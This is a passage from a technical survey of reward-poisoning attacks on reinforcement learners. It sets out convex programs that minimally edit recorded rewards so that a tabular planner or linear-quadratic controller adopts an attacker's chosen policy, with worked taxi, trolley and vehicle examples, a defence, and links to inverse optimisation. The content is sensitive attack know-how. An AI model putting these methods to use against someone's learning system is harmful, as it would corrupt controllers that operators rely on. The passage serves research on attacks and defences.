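An attacker who cares only about the route from a known starting state can avoid these costs. It can require the margin only in the states that the target policy reaches from there, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do. In the remaining states, the learner may choose whatever action is best for it, so the attacker needs an upper limit on what the learner could earn there. Let $U(s)$ be that limit. On the route, $U(s)=V^\dagger(s)$, and in every other state the attacker adds the constraints

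$$U(s)\ge R(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat P(s,a)\cdot U\qquad\text{for every action }a.$$

Any $U$ that satisfies them is at least as large as the best return from $s$. The attacker then requires $V^\dagger(s)\ge R(s,a)+\gamma\hat P(s,a)\cdot U+\varepsilon$ for every non-target action on the route. All of these constraints are linear, so the program remains convex. But the attacker no longer controls the learner's behaviour elsewhere. If the agent slips off the route or starts in a different cell, it may not follow $\pi^\dagger$.

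### The trace in the poisoned data

A minimal edit leaves evidence in the learner's Q-values. Wherever the attacker lowers the reward of a non-target action, that action's Q-value ends up exactly $\varepsilon$ below the target action's. In the poisoned taxi data, the Q-value of staying is exactly 1 below that of moving at both stands.

A learner can use this evidence even though it doesn't know the original rewards. It finds the neighbours with the smallest score gap and treats them as the set $\Theta$. By the lemma, the original rewards must equal the poisoned ones plus some non-negative multiple of each difference $\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}-\mu^{\pi^\dagger}$. The multiples could be arbitrarily large, so a policy whose visits resemble those of the target policy more than those of a neighbour in $\Theta$ could be arbitrarily bad under the original rewards. The defence of Banihashem and colleagues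 excludes such policies and uses a linear program to pick the one with the highest poisoned score among the rest. They proved that this policy scores at least as high under the original rewards as under the poisoned ones. For a taxi that is equally likely to start at either stand, the defence requires staying at least as often as moving. The driver can toss a coin every hour to decide, which earns 0.5 an hour on average under both sets of rewards. Under the original rewards, the target policy earns nothing and always staying earns 1.

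Equal gaps can occur without an attack. In the clean taxi data, moving is worse than staying by exactly 1 at both stands, while in the poisoned data it is better by exactly 1 at both. A learner that suspected an attack in the clean data would also choose between the two actions with equal probability, and would needlessly lose half its earnings.

The defence also depends on finding the tight constraints. Banihashem and colleagues counted a score gap as equal to the margin if the two differed by at most 0.0001, and then added random noise to the rewards. Noise added before the attack did less damage, because the attacker still solved its program exactly and the tight gaps still equalled the margin. Noise added afterwards hid some of the tight constraints and lowered the defence's score, although the defence still did better than no defence. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 made the defence more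 robust to noise, but it could then include neighbours unrelated to the attack, which lowered its score on data without noise. As described earlier, if the attacker's margin is above the learner's assumed limit, the defence can't detect the tight constraints at all.

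## How is the program built for a linear-quadratic controller?

The linear-quadratic regulator, the second learner that Ma and colleagues attack, computes its policy from a short formula instead of a table of Q-values. A table would not work for a moving vehicle, because its position, speed and the force on it can take infinitely many values. Once the attacker has chosen a policy to install, the formula leads to linear equations, although it is not linear in the learner's loss.

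### Linear dynamics and a quadratic loss

The state $s$ is now a list of $n$ numbers, and the action $a$, which engineers call the control, is a list of $m$ numbers. The next state is

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices and $w_t$ is random noise with mean zero. The reward is the negative of a quadratic loss,

$$L(s,a)=\tfrac12 s^\top Qs+q^\top s+\tfrac12a^\top Ra+c.$$

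The formulas below follow control theory in using $Q$ and $R$ for these weights, not for Q-values and rewards. $Q$ sets the penalty on the state, $R$ sets the penalty on large controls, $q$ shifts the point where the loss is lowest, and $c$ is a constant. $Q$ must be positive semidefinite, written $Q\succeq0$, which means that $s^\top Qs$ is never negative. $R$ must be positive definite, so every nonzero control has a positive penalty.

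A trolley on a straight track is a simple example. Its state $s_t$ is its distance from the middle, and the control $a_t$ is the distance a motor moves it in one step, so $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$. The loss is $\tfrac12Qs^2+\tfrac12Ra^2$, with scalar weights $Q$ and $R$. Increasing $Q$ relative to $R$ favors a faster return to the middle.

For such a system, the smallest expected discounted loss from state $s$ is itself quadratic, $V(s)=\tfrac12s^\top Xs+x^\top s+v$. The controller picks the $a$ that minimises $L(s,a)+\gamma V(As+Ba)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

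$$Ra+\gamma B^\top X(As+Ba)+\gamma B^\top x=0,$$

and solving for $a$ gives a linear rule, $a=Ks+k$, with

$$K=-\gamma(R+\gamma B^\top XB)^{-1}B^\top XA,\qquad k=-\gamma(R+\gamma B^\top XB)^{-1}B^\top x.$$

The matrix $K$ is the gain, which determines how strongly the control depends on the state. The vector $k$ is the offset, a fixed amount that the controller adds in every state. The noise affects only the constant $v$, so it does not change the rule.

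Putting the rule back into the Bellman equation gives two equations for the value function:

$$X=Q+\gamma A^\top XA-\gamma^2A^\top XB(R+\gamma B^\top XB)^{-1}B^\top XA,\qquad x=q+\gamma(A+BK)^\top x.$$

The first is the discounted Riccati equation, which can be solved by iteration, like the tabular planner's Bellman equation. For the trolley with $Q=R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, $X$ rises from 0 to 1, 1.47 and 1.57, and converges to 1.588. The gain is $-0.588$, so each step moves the trolley 59 per cent of the way back to the middle.

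### Fixing the target policy makes the equations linear

The attacker cannot change the learner's estimates of $A$ and $B$, so they are constants in its problem. The attacker can change only the fitted loss and, through it, the policy.

If the policy is also unknown, the Riccati equation is an obstacle, because it contains products of $X$ with itself and with an inverse that depends on $X$. For the trolley with $R=1$, the solution is $X=0$ when $Q=0$ and $X=1.588$ when $Q=1$. The midpoint of these two solutions is $Q=0.5$ and $X=0.794$, but the solution for $Q=0.5$ is $X=0.965$. The pairs $(Q,X)$ that solve the equation therefore do not form a convex set.

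The attacker, however, has already chosen the gain $K^\dagger$ and the offset $k^\dagger$ that it wants. It can multiply both formulas for the rule by $R+\gamma B^\top XB$. This matrix always has an inverse when $R$ is positive definite and $X\succeq0$, so the multiplication neither adds nor removes solutions. In the Riccati equation, the factors after $\gamma A^\top XB$ in the last term are exactly $K$ up to sign, and the attacker can replace them with $K^\dagger$. The result is

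$$
\begin{aligned}
(R+\gamma B^\top XB)K^\dagger&=-\gamma B^\top XA,\\
(R+\gamma B^\top XB)k^\dagger&=-\gamma B^\top x,\\
X&=Q+\gamma A^\top X(A+BK^\dagger),\\
x&=q+\gamma(A+BK^\dagger)^\top x.
\end{aligned}
$$

No term contains more than one of the unknowns $Q$, $R$, $q$, $X$ and $x$, so all four equations are linear. The same idea appears in the tabular attack, where the value of the target action replaces the maximum over actions.

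Suppose the attacker wants the trolley to have a gain of $-0.5$, so that it covers only half of the remaining distance in each step. The first equation becomes $-0.5(R+0.9X)=-0.9X$, which gives $X=R/0.9$. The third gives $Q=X-0.45X=0.55X\approx0.611R$. Every loss with $Q/R\approx0.611$ therefore produces the target gain. These losses form a ray from the origin in the $(R,Q)$ plane, which is a convex set.

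Control theorists knew this linear structure long before anyone applied it to poisoning. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) credits a 1994 book by Boyd and colleagues with the corresponding formulation for finding $Q$ and $R$ from a known gain.

The program's structure depends on the dynamics staying constant. Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, steer a learner towards a preset gain by changing the dynamics it observes but not its loss weights. In their setting, an intruder learns from measurements how best to disturb a system, and the defender adds a feedback signal so that the intruder learns a less harmful disturbance. The unknown feedback multiplies the unknown value matrix, and the defender has to use an iterative method to solve a Riccati equation coupled with a second matrix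 equation. King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, propose editing the recorded states, which also leads to products of unknowns and only approximately optimal attacks.

### Why this attack needs no policy margin

The tabular attacker needs a margin because two actions can tie for best. For the linear-quadratic controller, the expected loss is a strictly convex function of the control, so exactly one control is best in every state. The attacker can therefore require the learned rule to equal the target rule without adding a margin, and the feasible set already includes its boundary.

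Ma and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ for a different purpose. Their learner accepts only losses with $R\succeq\varepsilon I$, so a control of length 1 always has a penalty of at least $\varepsilon/2$. Without this condition, setting $Q$, $R$, $q$, $X$ and $x$ to zero would solve the four linear equations for every target. This solution is useless because a learner with that loss would be indifferent between all policies. On the trolley's ray, it is the origin, which the condition $R\ge\varepsilon$ excludes. The condition does not rule out any gain, since multiplying all the weights of a loss by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged.

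Without a margin, the installed policy also has no buffer against errors. A tabular learner still adopts exactly the target policy if the errors in its rewards stay below a threshold, but any small error changes the linear-quadratic controller's policy slightly. In the trolley's case, if new records raise the fitted ratio $Q/R$ by 10 per cent, the gain moves from $-0.5$ to about $-0.517$.

### The learner's own constraints

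The learner fits its loss to the recorded rewards by least squares:

$$(\hat Q,\hat R,\hat q,\hat c)=\arg\min_{Q\succeq0,\;R\succeq\varepsilon I,\;q,\;c}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(L(s_t,a_t)+r_t\big)^2.$$

Without the two matrix constraints, fitting the loss would be ordinary linear regression. Let $\theta$ be the vector of loss parameters, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix, with one row per record, that maps $\theta$ to the predicted losses $\Phi\theta$. The regression solution satisfies $\Phi^\top(\Phi\theta+\mathbf r)=0$, which is linear in both the parameters and the rewards. The rewards $\mathbf r$ are added to the predicted losses because the reward is the negative of the loss.

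The constraints, however, can make the attacker's feasible set non-convex. In the trolley example, if the regression gives a negative $Q$, the learner sets $Q$ to zero and refits the other parameters. So either the derivative of the squared error with respect to $Q$ is zero, or $Q$ is zero. These two cases give different sets of equations, so the feasible set is a union of pieces, as in the linear bilevel programs. With matrices, the pieces merge into curved regions, but the union is still not convex in general.

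Ma and colleagues solve a stricter problem instead. They let the learner run the plain regression and make the attacker responsible for ensuring that the result satisfies the constraints:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\mathbf r,\,\theta,\,X,\,x}\quad&\lVert\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\rVert_\alpha\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\text{the four linear equations for }K^\dagger\text{ and }k^\dagger,\\
&\Phi^\top(\Phi\theta+\mathbf r)=0,\\
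&Q\succeq0,\quad R\succeq\varepsilon I,\quad X\succeq0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, because the average of two such matrices is again positive semidefinite. The whole problem is therefore a convex program, and it is a semidefinite program when the norm is the 1-, 2- or $\infty$-norm. Any edit the program finds also works on the real learner, because if the best of all losses satisfies the constraints, it is also the best of those that satisfy them.

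The reverse does not hold, so the stricter problem can miss attacks that need only small changes to the rewards. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that minimises $(a+3)^2$ over $a\ge0$ and therefore chooses 0. The stricter version requires the unconstrained minimiser, $-3$, to be non-negative, so it has no solution. In a similar example with the trolley, suppose noise in the rewards makes the regression return $Q=-0.1$, and the attacker wants the trolley never to move. The learner replaces $-0.1$ with zero, which leaves no penalty for being away from the middle, so it adopts the target gain of 0 without any attack. The stricter program would still edit the rewards until the regression gave a $Q$ of exactly zero.

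### When the stricter program loses nothing

Ma and colleagues say that solving the stricter program "in general gives a suboptimal solution". Under the 2-norm, though, the solution is optimal whenever the plain regression on the original data already satisfies the learner's constraints.

Let the distance between two losses be the Euclidean length of the difference between their predictions on the records. The learner's constrained fit is then the permitted loss closest to the regression's result, which is the projection of that result onto the convex set of permitted losses. The smallest edit that moves the regression's result by a given distance has a 2-norm equal to that distance.

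An edit may instead move the regression's result outside the permitted set, and the learner then projects it back to some loss $\theta$. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, and it leaves the original fit unchanged because that fit is already in the set. So $\theta$ is at least as close to the original fit as the unprojected result was. The attacker could therefore reach $\theta$ directly with an edit that is no larger, which the stricter program allows. This argument relies on Euclidean distance, so it does not extend to the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm.

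### Which policies the attacker can install

A tabular attacker can force any policy. Against a linear-quadratic learner, the target has to be a linear rule, and even some linear rules are out of reach. For the trolley, solving the linear equations for a general gain $K=-g$ gives

$$X=\frac{g}{0.9\,(1-g)}\,R,\qquad \frac QR=\frac{g\,(0.1+0.9g)}{0.9\,(1-g)}.$$

With $R>0$, the condition $X\ge0$ requires $0\le g<1$. As $g$ rises from 0 towards 1, the ratio $Q/R$ grows from 0 without limit. The attacker can therefore install exactly the gains in $(-1,0]$.

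| Target gain | Required $Q/R$ | Behaviour of the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never moves |
| $-0.2$ | 0.078 | Covers a fifth of the remaining distance per step |
| $-0.5$ | 0.611 | Covers half |
| $-0.9$ | 9.1 | Covers nine-tenths |
| $-1$ | none | Would reach the middle in one step |
| $-1.5$ | none | Would overshoot by half the distance |

The excluded gains would never be optimal for the learner. With a gain of $-1.5$, a trolley 2 metres to the right of the middle moves 3 metres and ends up 1 metre to the left. A gain of $-0.5$ moves it only 1 metre and leaves it 1 metre to the right, where the future loss is the same. A positive gain incurs a loss for moving the trolley away from the middle. A gain of $-1$ would be optimal only if moving incurred no loss.

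This restriction comes from the form of the loss that the learner fits. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, allow an extra term that multiplies states by controls. They prove that every linear rule that stabilises the system is then optimal for some positive-definite loss. One of their proofs is based on penalising any departure from the desired rule. For the trolley, the loss $(a+1.5s)^2$ is zero whenever the gain is $-1.5$, and expanding the square produces the extra term $3as$. If the learner also fitted this term, an attacker could install far more gains, and the equations would remain linear. Ma and colleagues' learner doesn't fit it, so their attacker first chooses a loss of the permitted form and then computes the target policy from it, which guarantees that at least one suitable loss exists.

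The offset $k^\dagger$ is much less restricted than the gain. For any vector $x$, the attacker can satisfy the fourth equation by setting $q=x-\gamma(A+BK^\dagger)^\top x$. If the columns of $B$ are linearly independent, $B^\top x$ can take any value, so every offset is feasible with any feasible gain.

If the state penalty $Q$ is zero, the Riccati equation can have more than one positive semidefinite solution. Zanon and Bemporad give the example of a system $s_{t+1}=2s_t+a_t$ with loss $a^2$ and no discounting, where the two non-negative solutions correspond to gains of 0 and $-1.5$. A gain of 0 incurs no loss, so a learner that simply minimises its loss would choose it, but the gain of $-1.5$, which stops the state from growing, also satisfies the attacker's equations. Ma and colleagues describe the positive semidefinite solution as unique, which is correct if $Q$ is positive definite but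 not always if $Q$ is only semidefinite. An attacker can avoid the ambiguity by requiring $Q\succeq\delta I$ for some small $\delta>0$, which is another convex constraint.

### An attack on the trolley

Suppose the learner knows that $q=c=0$ and has two records. In the first, the trolley is at distance 2 and the motor is off, so the reward is $-2Q$. In the second, the trolley is in the middle and the motor moves it by 2, so the reward is $-2R$. Both rewards are $-2$, so the learner fits $Q=R=1$ and adopts a gain of $-0.588$. The attacker wants a gain of $-0.5$, which requires $Q=0.611R$. Since the rewards are proportional to the weights, the attacker only has to find the point on the ray $Q=0.611R$ that is closest to $(1,1)$.

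| Norm minimised | Reward for distance | Reward for movement | Fitted $Q$ | Fitted $R$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | $-1.22$ | $-2$ | 0.61 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 2-norm | $-1.43$ | $-2.35$ | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| $\infty$-norm | $-1.52$ | $-2.48$ | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.48 |

In the last two rows, the attacker makes distance look less harmful and movement look more harmful. Under the 1-norm, it changes only the reward for distance. It could instead raise $R$ to 1.64 and leave $Q$ unchanged, but that change would measure 1.27 in the 1-norm.

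### When the data determine the loss

The regression has a single solution only if the columns of $\Phi$ are linearly independent, so that no two different losses make the same predictions on all the records. Ma (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, writes out this matrix with separate columns for the entries $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$. Both columns contain the same product of states, so taken literally the condition fails for any system with more than one state variable. The matrices are symmetric, however, and it is enough to count each pair of entries once. The loss then has

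$$\frac{n(n+1)}2+\frac{m(m+1)}2+n+1$$

parameters. For a vehicle with four state variables and two control variables this is $10+3+4+1=18$, so at least 18 records are necessary.

Even a large data set can fail the test if its controls are too regular. If the trolley always used a gain of $-0.5$ during data collection, then $a^2=0.25s^2$ in every record, and the learner could not distinguish a penalty on movement from a penalty on distance. Random controls solve this problem, but their lengths must vary too. If every control had length 1, the learner could add any number to every diagonal entry of $R$, subtract half of it from $c$, and predict the same losses. The optimal policy depends on $R$ but not on $c$, so these equally good fits lead to different policies.

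Ma and colleagues draw their vehicle's two-dimensional controls uniformly "in a unit sphere", which could mean the whole disc or only its edge. The data can determine the loss if the controls cover the whole disc, but if they lie only on the edge, more than one loss fits the data equally well. The attacker's program then guarantees only that one of the best fits leads to the target policy, and the learner may pick a different one.

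### The shape of the smallest edit

The learner's regression depends on the rewards only through $\Phi^\top\mathbf r$, a list with one number for each loss parameter (18 for the vehicle). To produce a particular fitted loss, an attacker must change these numbers by fixed amounts. Many different edits to the rewards would do this, and the attacker chooses one with the smallest norm.

Under the 2-norm, any part of an edit that is orthogonal to all the columns of $\Phi$ makes the edit larger without affecting the fit. The smallest edit has no such part, so it is a weighted sum of the columns. This means that the change to a record's reward is a quadratic function of its state and control,

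$$r_t-r^0_t=L^0(s_t,a_t)-L^*(s_t,a_t),$$

where $L^0$ is the loss that the regression finds in the original data and $L^*$ is the one it finds after the attack. Almost every record changes, and similar records change by similar amounts. The tabular attacker's rule of shifting all the records of a pair equally has become a smooth function over the whole state space. The attacker can also drop the 400 rewards from the program and search directly for the loss with the target policy whose predictions are closest to those of $L^0$.

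Under the 1-norm, by contrast, the attacker can confine the changes to a few records. Once the attacker has chosen the best loss, minimising the total absolute change is a linear program with 18 equations. As in the tabular attack, some optimal solution lies at a corner, where at most 18 of the changes are nonzero. A 1-norm attack on the vehicle therefore never needs to change more than 18 records, whether the data set has 400 or 400,000. By a similar argument, some optimal edit under the $\infty$-norm changes at least 383 of 400 rewards by the same amount, some up and some down.

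### The vehicle experiment

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane. Its state is two position coordinates and two velocities, and the control is a force that acts for 0.1 seconds. The vehicle has a mass of 1 and a friction coefficient of 0.5, and random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.01 affect its motion. The original loss has $Q=I$, $R=0.1I$, $q=0$ and $c=0$, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy for this loss drives the vehicle to the origin and stops it there.

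The vehicle started at position $(1,1)$ with velocity $(1,-0.5)$, and random forces were applied for 400 steps to collect data. The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop near $(0,1)$ instead of at its original destination. To compute the target policy, the attacker moved the minimum of the original loss to the new destination and used the learner's estimated dynamics. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner adopted the target policy to the precision printed in the paper.

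| | 2-norm attack | 1-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the original rewards | 112.94 | 2,088.57 |
| Norm of the edit | 0.73 | 5.44 |
| Edit relative to the original rewards | 0.65% | 0.26% |
| Records changed | nearly all of 400 | 10 of 400 |

The 2-norm attack changes a typical reward by about 0.04, while a typical reward has a size between 5 and 6. The 1-norm attack changes ten rewards, well within the limit of 18, by an average of 0.54. The original rewards contain no noise, so if the data determine the loss, the regression recovers the loss exactly, and the recovered loss satisfies the learner's constraints. In that case, the edit of size 0.73 is the smallest possible attack under the 2-norm, not just the smallest that the stricter program allows.

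The NeurIPS reviewer's objection to such percentages in Ma and colleagues' paper applies here too, and the reported norms are enough to centre the rewards. None of the original rewards is positive, so their 1-norm gives their mean, $-2088.57/400\approx-5.22$. If both attacks started from the same data, subtracting the mean reduces the 2-norm from 112.94 to about 43.0, and the edit is 1.7 per cent of that.

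The target was also easy to reach. The entries of the gain in the original and poisoned policies agree to within about 0.00001. The attack changes almost only the offset, which moves from practically zero to $(-0.01,\,1.35)$. This is expected, because moving the destination to a state $s^\dagger$ where the vehicle can rest turns the rule $a=Ks$ into $a=K(s-s^\dagger)$, which has the same gain and the offset $-Ks^\dagger$. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) describes the same separation for a controller that plans a limited number of steps ahead. If $Q$ and $R$ are fixed, so is the gain, and the offset is a linear function of the linear loss terms. An attacker who wanted the vehicle to steer more sharply or brake later would have to change the balance between the quadratic penalties, and the experiment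 doesn't measure how large a change to the rewards this would require.

The attacker also had many losses to choose from. The vehicle's loss has 18 parameters, and $X$ and $x$ add 14 unknowns, but the target policy imposes at most 24 independent equations. The attacker can therefore adjust the loss in at least eight directions without changing the policy. Zanon and Bemporad prove in a similar setting that infinitely many losses give the same gain.

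This freedom can allow an attack to make much smaller reward changes than the obvious edit, which rewards each record according to its vertical position. Under the true dynamics, one unit of upward velocity moves the vehicle 0.1 units higher from the next step on. If each unit of height earns 1 per step, this extra height is worth $0.1\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.9$ in discounted reward. Rewarding upward velocity at 0.9 per unit therefore produces exactly the same policy as rewarding height at 1 per unit. Friction keeps the velocity low while random forces let the position drift, so in data like these the velocity edit is usually smaller.

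Such an attack aims to produce a controller that works but steers the system to the wrong destination. Other recent work, such as *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), instead poisons the data a designer uses to identify the system, so that the resulting controller makes the system unstable.

### Two slips in the published derivation

Ma and colleagues write the control penalty as $a^\top Ra$, without the factor of ½ in the loss above, but their formula for the gain is correct only with that factor. In their derivation of the Riccati equation, the penalty becomes $\tfrac12a^\top Ra$ when they collect the quadratic terms. For the loss as printed, every $R$ in the gain and the Riccati equation should be $2R$, and a gain of $-0.5$ for the trolley would require a ratio of 1.22 instead of 0.611.

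In the vehicle experiment, the reported optimal gain is $-1.32$ on position and $-2.39$ on velocity for each axis. Solving the Riccati equation with a penalty of $\tfrac12a^\top Ra$ and $R=0.1I$ reproduces these numbers, whereas the printed loss would give about $-0.92$ and $-1.66$, so the experiment used the penalty with the factor of $\tfrac12$. The slip doesn't affect convexity, because replacing $R$ with $2R$ preserves linearity. But an attacker who fitted the printed loss and then used the printed gain formula would install the wrong gain in a learner that optimised that loss correctly.

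The other slip is in the proof that the attack is feasible. The proof sets each poisoned reward to $r_t=L^\dagger(s_t,a_t)$, where $L^\dagger$ is the loss from which the attacker computed the target policy. Rewards are negative losses, so the regression would return $-L^\dagger$, whose negative control penalty violates the constraint on $R$. With $r_t=-L^\dagger(s_t,a_t)$, the regression returns $L^\dagger$ with no error, and the other constraints hold because the target policy is optimal for that loss, so the proof works. Ma repeats both slips in the thesis version two years later.

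## How does the problem relate to inverse reinforcement learning and reward shaping?

For both learners, the attacker searches among the rewards that make a chosen policy optimal. Researchers had described these sets of rewards long before anyone used them for poisoning, because they also arise in other problems. For example, explaining an expert's behaviour requires knowing which rewards would make it optimal. Similarly, a shop that wants to change its customers' behaviour needs incentives that make the new behaviour worthwhile.

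### The condition of Ng and Russell

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all such reward functions for a known policy. In their basic case the reward depends only on the state, so $R$ is a list with one number per state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for a learner that takes action $a$ in every state. Then $\pi^\dagger$ is optimal if and only if, in every state,

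$$(P^\dagger-P_a)(I-\gamma P^\dagger)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every action }a.$$

Since $(I-\gamma P^\dagger)^{-1}R$ is the value $V^\dagger$, this means that the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under the target action as under any other action.

The reduced tabular program contains the same condition. Its constraint is $V^\dagger(s)-R(s,a)-\gamma\hat P(s,a)\cdot V^\dagger\ge\varepsilon$. If the reward depends only on the state, then $V^\dagger(s)=R(s)+\gamma P^\dagger(s)\cdot V^\dagger$, where $P^\dagger(s)$ is the row of $P^\dagger$ for state $s$. The immediate reward cancels, which leaves

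$$\gamma\,\big(P^\dagger(s)-\hat P(s,a)\big)\cdot V^\dagger\ \ge\ \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is Ng and Russell's inequality multiplied by $\gamma$. The attacker's constraints therefore generalise theirs by adding a margin and allowing a separate reward for each action.

The second change allows more policies to be strictly optimal. If the taxi's reward depended only on its location, moving from the station would be strictly better than staying only if the airport were more valuable, and moving from the airport would be strictly better only if the station were more valuable. No reward satisfies both conditions, so "always move" can at best tie with the alternatives. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, pointed out the same problem for a policy of always staying. They also noted that rewarding state-action pairs removes the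 problem, because any policy becomes strictly optimal if the pairs it chooses earn a positive reward and all others earn zero. Eleven years later, Ma and colleagues proved feasibility using the same reward table with a constant subtracted.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe geometrically when a reward can make the target policy optimal. Each comparison between the target action and another action gives a vector $F$, and the reward must satisfy $F\cdot R\ge0$ for every such vector. If the origin lies outside the convex hull of these vectors, some reward makes the policy strictly optimal. If the origin lies in the interior, only the zero reward makes the policy optimal. If it lies on the boundary, some nonzero rewards also make the policy optimal, but none makes it strictly optimal. The taxi with state-only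 rewards is a boundary case because its two vectors point in opposite directions.

### Explaining a policy and installing one

The zero reward always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, but it makes every policy optimal, so it doesn't explain why the observed policy was chosen. To exclude it, they proposed a linear program for finding a reward under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives. The program maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between the policy's action and the next best one, minus a penalty $\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$, with a limit on the size of each reward.

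For the taxi with one reward per state-action pair, the two gaps for "always move" add up to the rewards for moving minus the rewards for staying. If rewards are limited to an absolute value of at most 1 and $\lambda<1$, Ng and Russell's program returns 1 for moving and $-1$ for staying. If $\lambda>1$, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the program returns the zero reward. The nonzero reward has a margin of 2 and is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ away from the recorded rewards in the 2-norm. An attacker can achieve the same margin with an edit of size 3, because the attacker uses the recorded rewards and the program does not.

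Komanduru and Honorio instead minimise $\lVert R\rVert_1$ subject to $F\cdot R\ge1$. Apart from the factor $\gamma$, this is the 1-norm attack on a data set whose original rewards are all zero. The margin of 1 is arbitrary for an observer, since doubling all the rewards doubles the gaps and leaves the policy unchanged. It matters to an attacker because the original data fix the scale of the rewards, so a larger margin requires a larger edit.

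The two problems also differ in how much the accuracy of the transition estimates matters. An observer wants a reward that explains the policy in the real environment. Komanduru and Honorio proved that on the order of $\frac{n^2}{\beta^2}\log(nk)$ samples are enough for this, where $n$ is the number of states, $k$ is the number of actions and $\beta$ is a margin that some reward with a 1-norm of 1 achieves. In the boundary case $\beta$ is zero, and no finite number of samples gives a guarantee. The attacker can make the learner adopt $\pi^\dagger$ even with inaccurate estimates, because the learner plans with the same fitted transitions that the attacker used.

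A third problem, which combines elements of both, is how a teacher can choose demonstrations so that an inverse reinforcement learner infers a particular reward. Ma and colleagues call teaching and attacking mathematically equivalent, but this learner receives only states and actions, so there are no recorded rewards to edit.

### Changing an objective as little as possible

Operations researchers had already studied minimal changes. In inverse optimisation, as Ahuja and Orlin (2001) define it, we are given an optimisation problem with cost vector $c$ and a feasible solution $x^0$, and we find the cost vector $d$ that makes $x^0$ optimal and minimises $\lVert d-c\rVert_p$. Suppose a ring road takes 24 minutes and the route through the centre takes 20. The smallest change in the 2-norm that makes the ring road a shortest route is to subtract 2 minutes from the ring road and add 2 to the central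 route.

When the original problem is a linear program, the inverse problem is also a linear program under the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*). Suppose the original problem minimises $c\cdot x$ subject to $Ax\ge b$. Then $x^0$ is optimal under $d$ exactly when there are multipliers $\lambda\ge0$ with $A^\top\lambda=d$ that are zero for every constraint that $x^0$ satisfies with strict inequality. This last requirement, called complementary slackness, normally contains products of $\lambda$ and $x$, but here $x^0$ is given, so all the conditions are linear in the unknowns $d$ and $\lambda$.

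A planner's problem fits this form because it can choose occupancies instead of actions. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the occupancy of a state-action pair and $d_0$ the distribution of starting states. The planner solves

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\ \text{ for all }s'.$$

The rewards are the coefficients of the objective, and the transitions appear only in the constraints. If every state is a possible starting state, complementary slackness for $\pi^\dagger$ requires values $V$ with

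$$V(s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\hat P(s,a)\cdot V\ \text{ for target pairs},\qquad V(s)\ge R(s,a)+\gamma\hat P(s,a)\cdot V\ \text{ for the others}.$$

Chan and colleagues credit Erkin and colleagues (2010) with the program that minimises $\lVert R-R^0\rVert_p$ under these constraints. The equations make $V$ equal to $V^\dagger$, and the slack in each inequality is the gap $g(s,a)$. The program is the same as the attack on the tabular planner with one record per state-action pair and no margin. Its 2-norm solution for the taxi is the earlier tie at 0.5, because inverse optimisation requires only that the given policy be among the best.

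Chan and colleagues observe that inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimisation developed alongside each other with little exchange. Ma and colleagues cite neither Ahuja and Orlin nor Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Dong (2026) classifies Ng and Russell's method as inverse optimisation.

### The 2-norm attack as a projection

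Each margin constraint restricts the recorded rewards to one side of a flat boundary, so the reward lists that make the attack succeed form a polyhedron. The 2-norm attack projects the original list onto this polyhedron, moving it to the nearest point. Projection never increases the distance between two lists. If the rewards in the attacker's copy of the data are a distance of 0.1 from the learner's, the poisoned list computed from that copy is therefore at most 0.1 from the one computed from the correct data.

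Changing the margin $\varepsilon$ shifts the polyhedron without changing its shape. With $\varepsilon=0$ the polyhedron is a cone, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number multiplies all the gaps by the same number. Let $\bar R$ be the table with reward $\varepsilon$ for target pairs and 0 for the others, which makes every gap exactly $\varepsilon$. The gaps are linear in the rewards, so a table has gaps of at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when subtracting $\bar R$ from it leaves gaps of at least 0. The attacker can therefore subtract $\bar R$ from the data, project the result onto the cone and add $\bar R$ back. For the taxi with $\varepsilon=1$, subtracting $\bar R$ leaves rewards of 1 for staying and $-1$ for moving. Projecting onto the cone sets them all to 0, so that staying and moving tie, and adding $\bar R$ gives the same solution as before, with rewards of 0 for staying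 and 1 for moving.

### Which linear rules are optimal for some loss?

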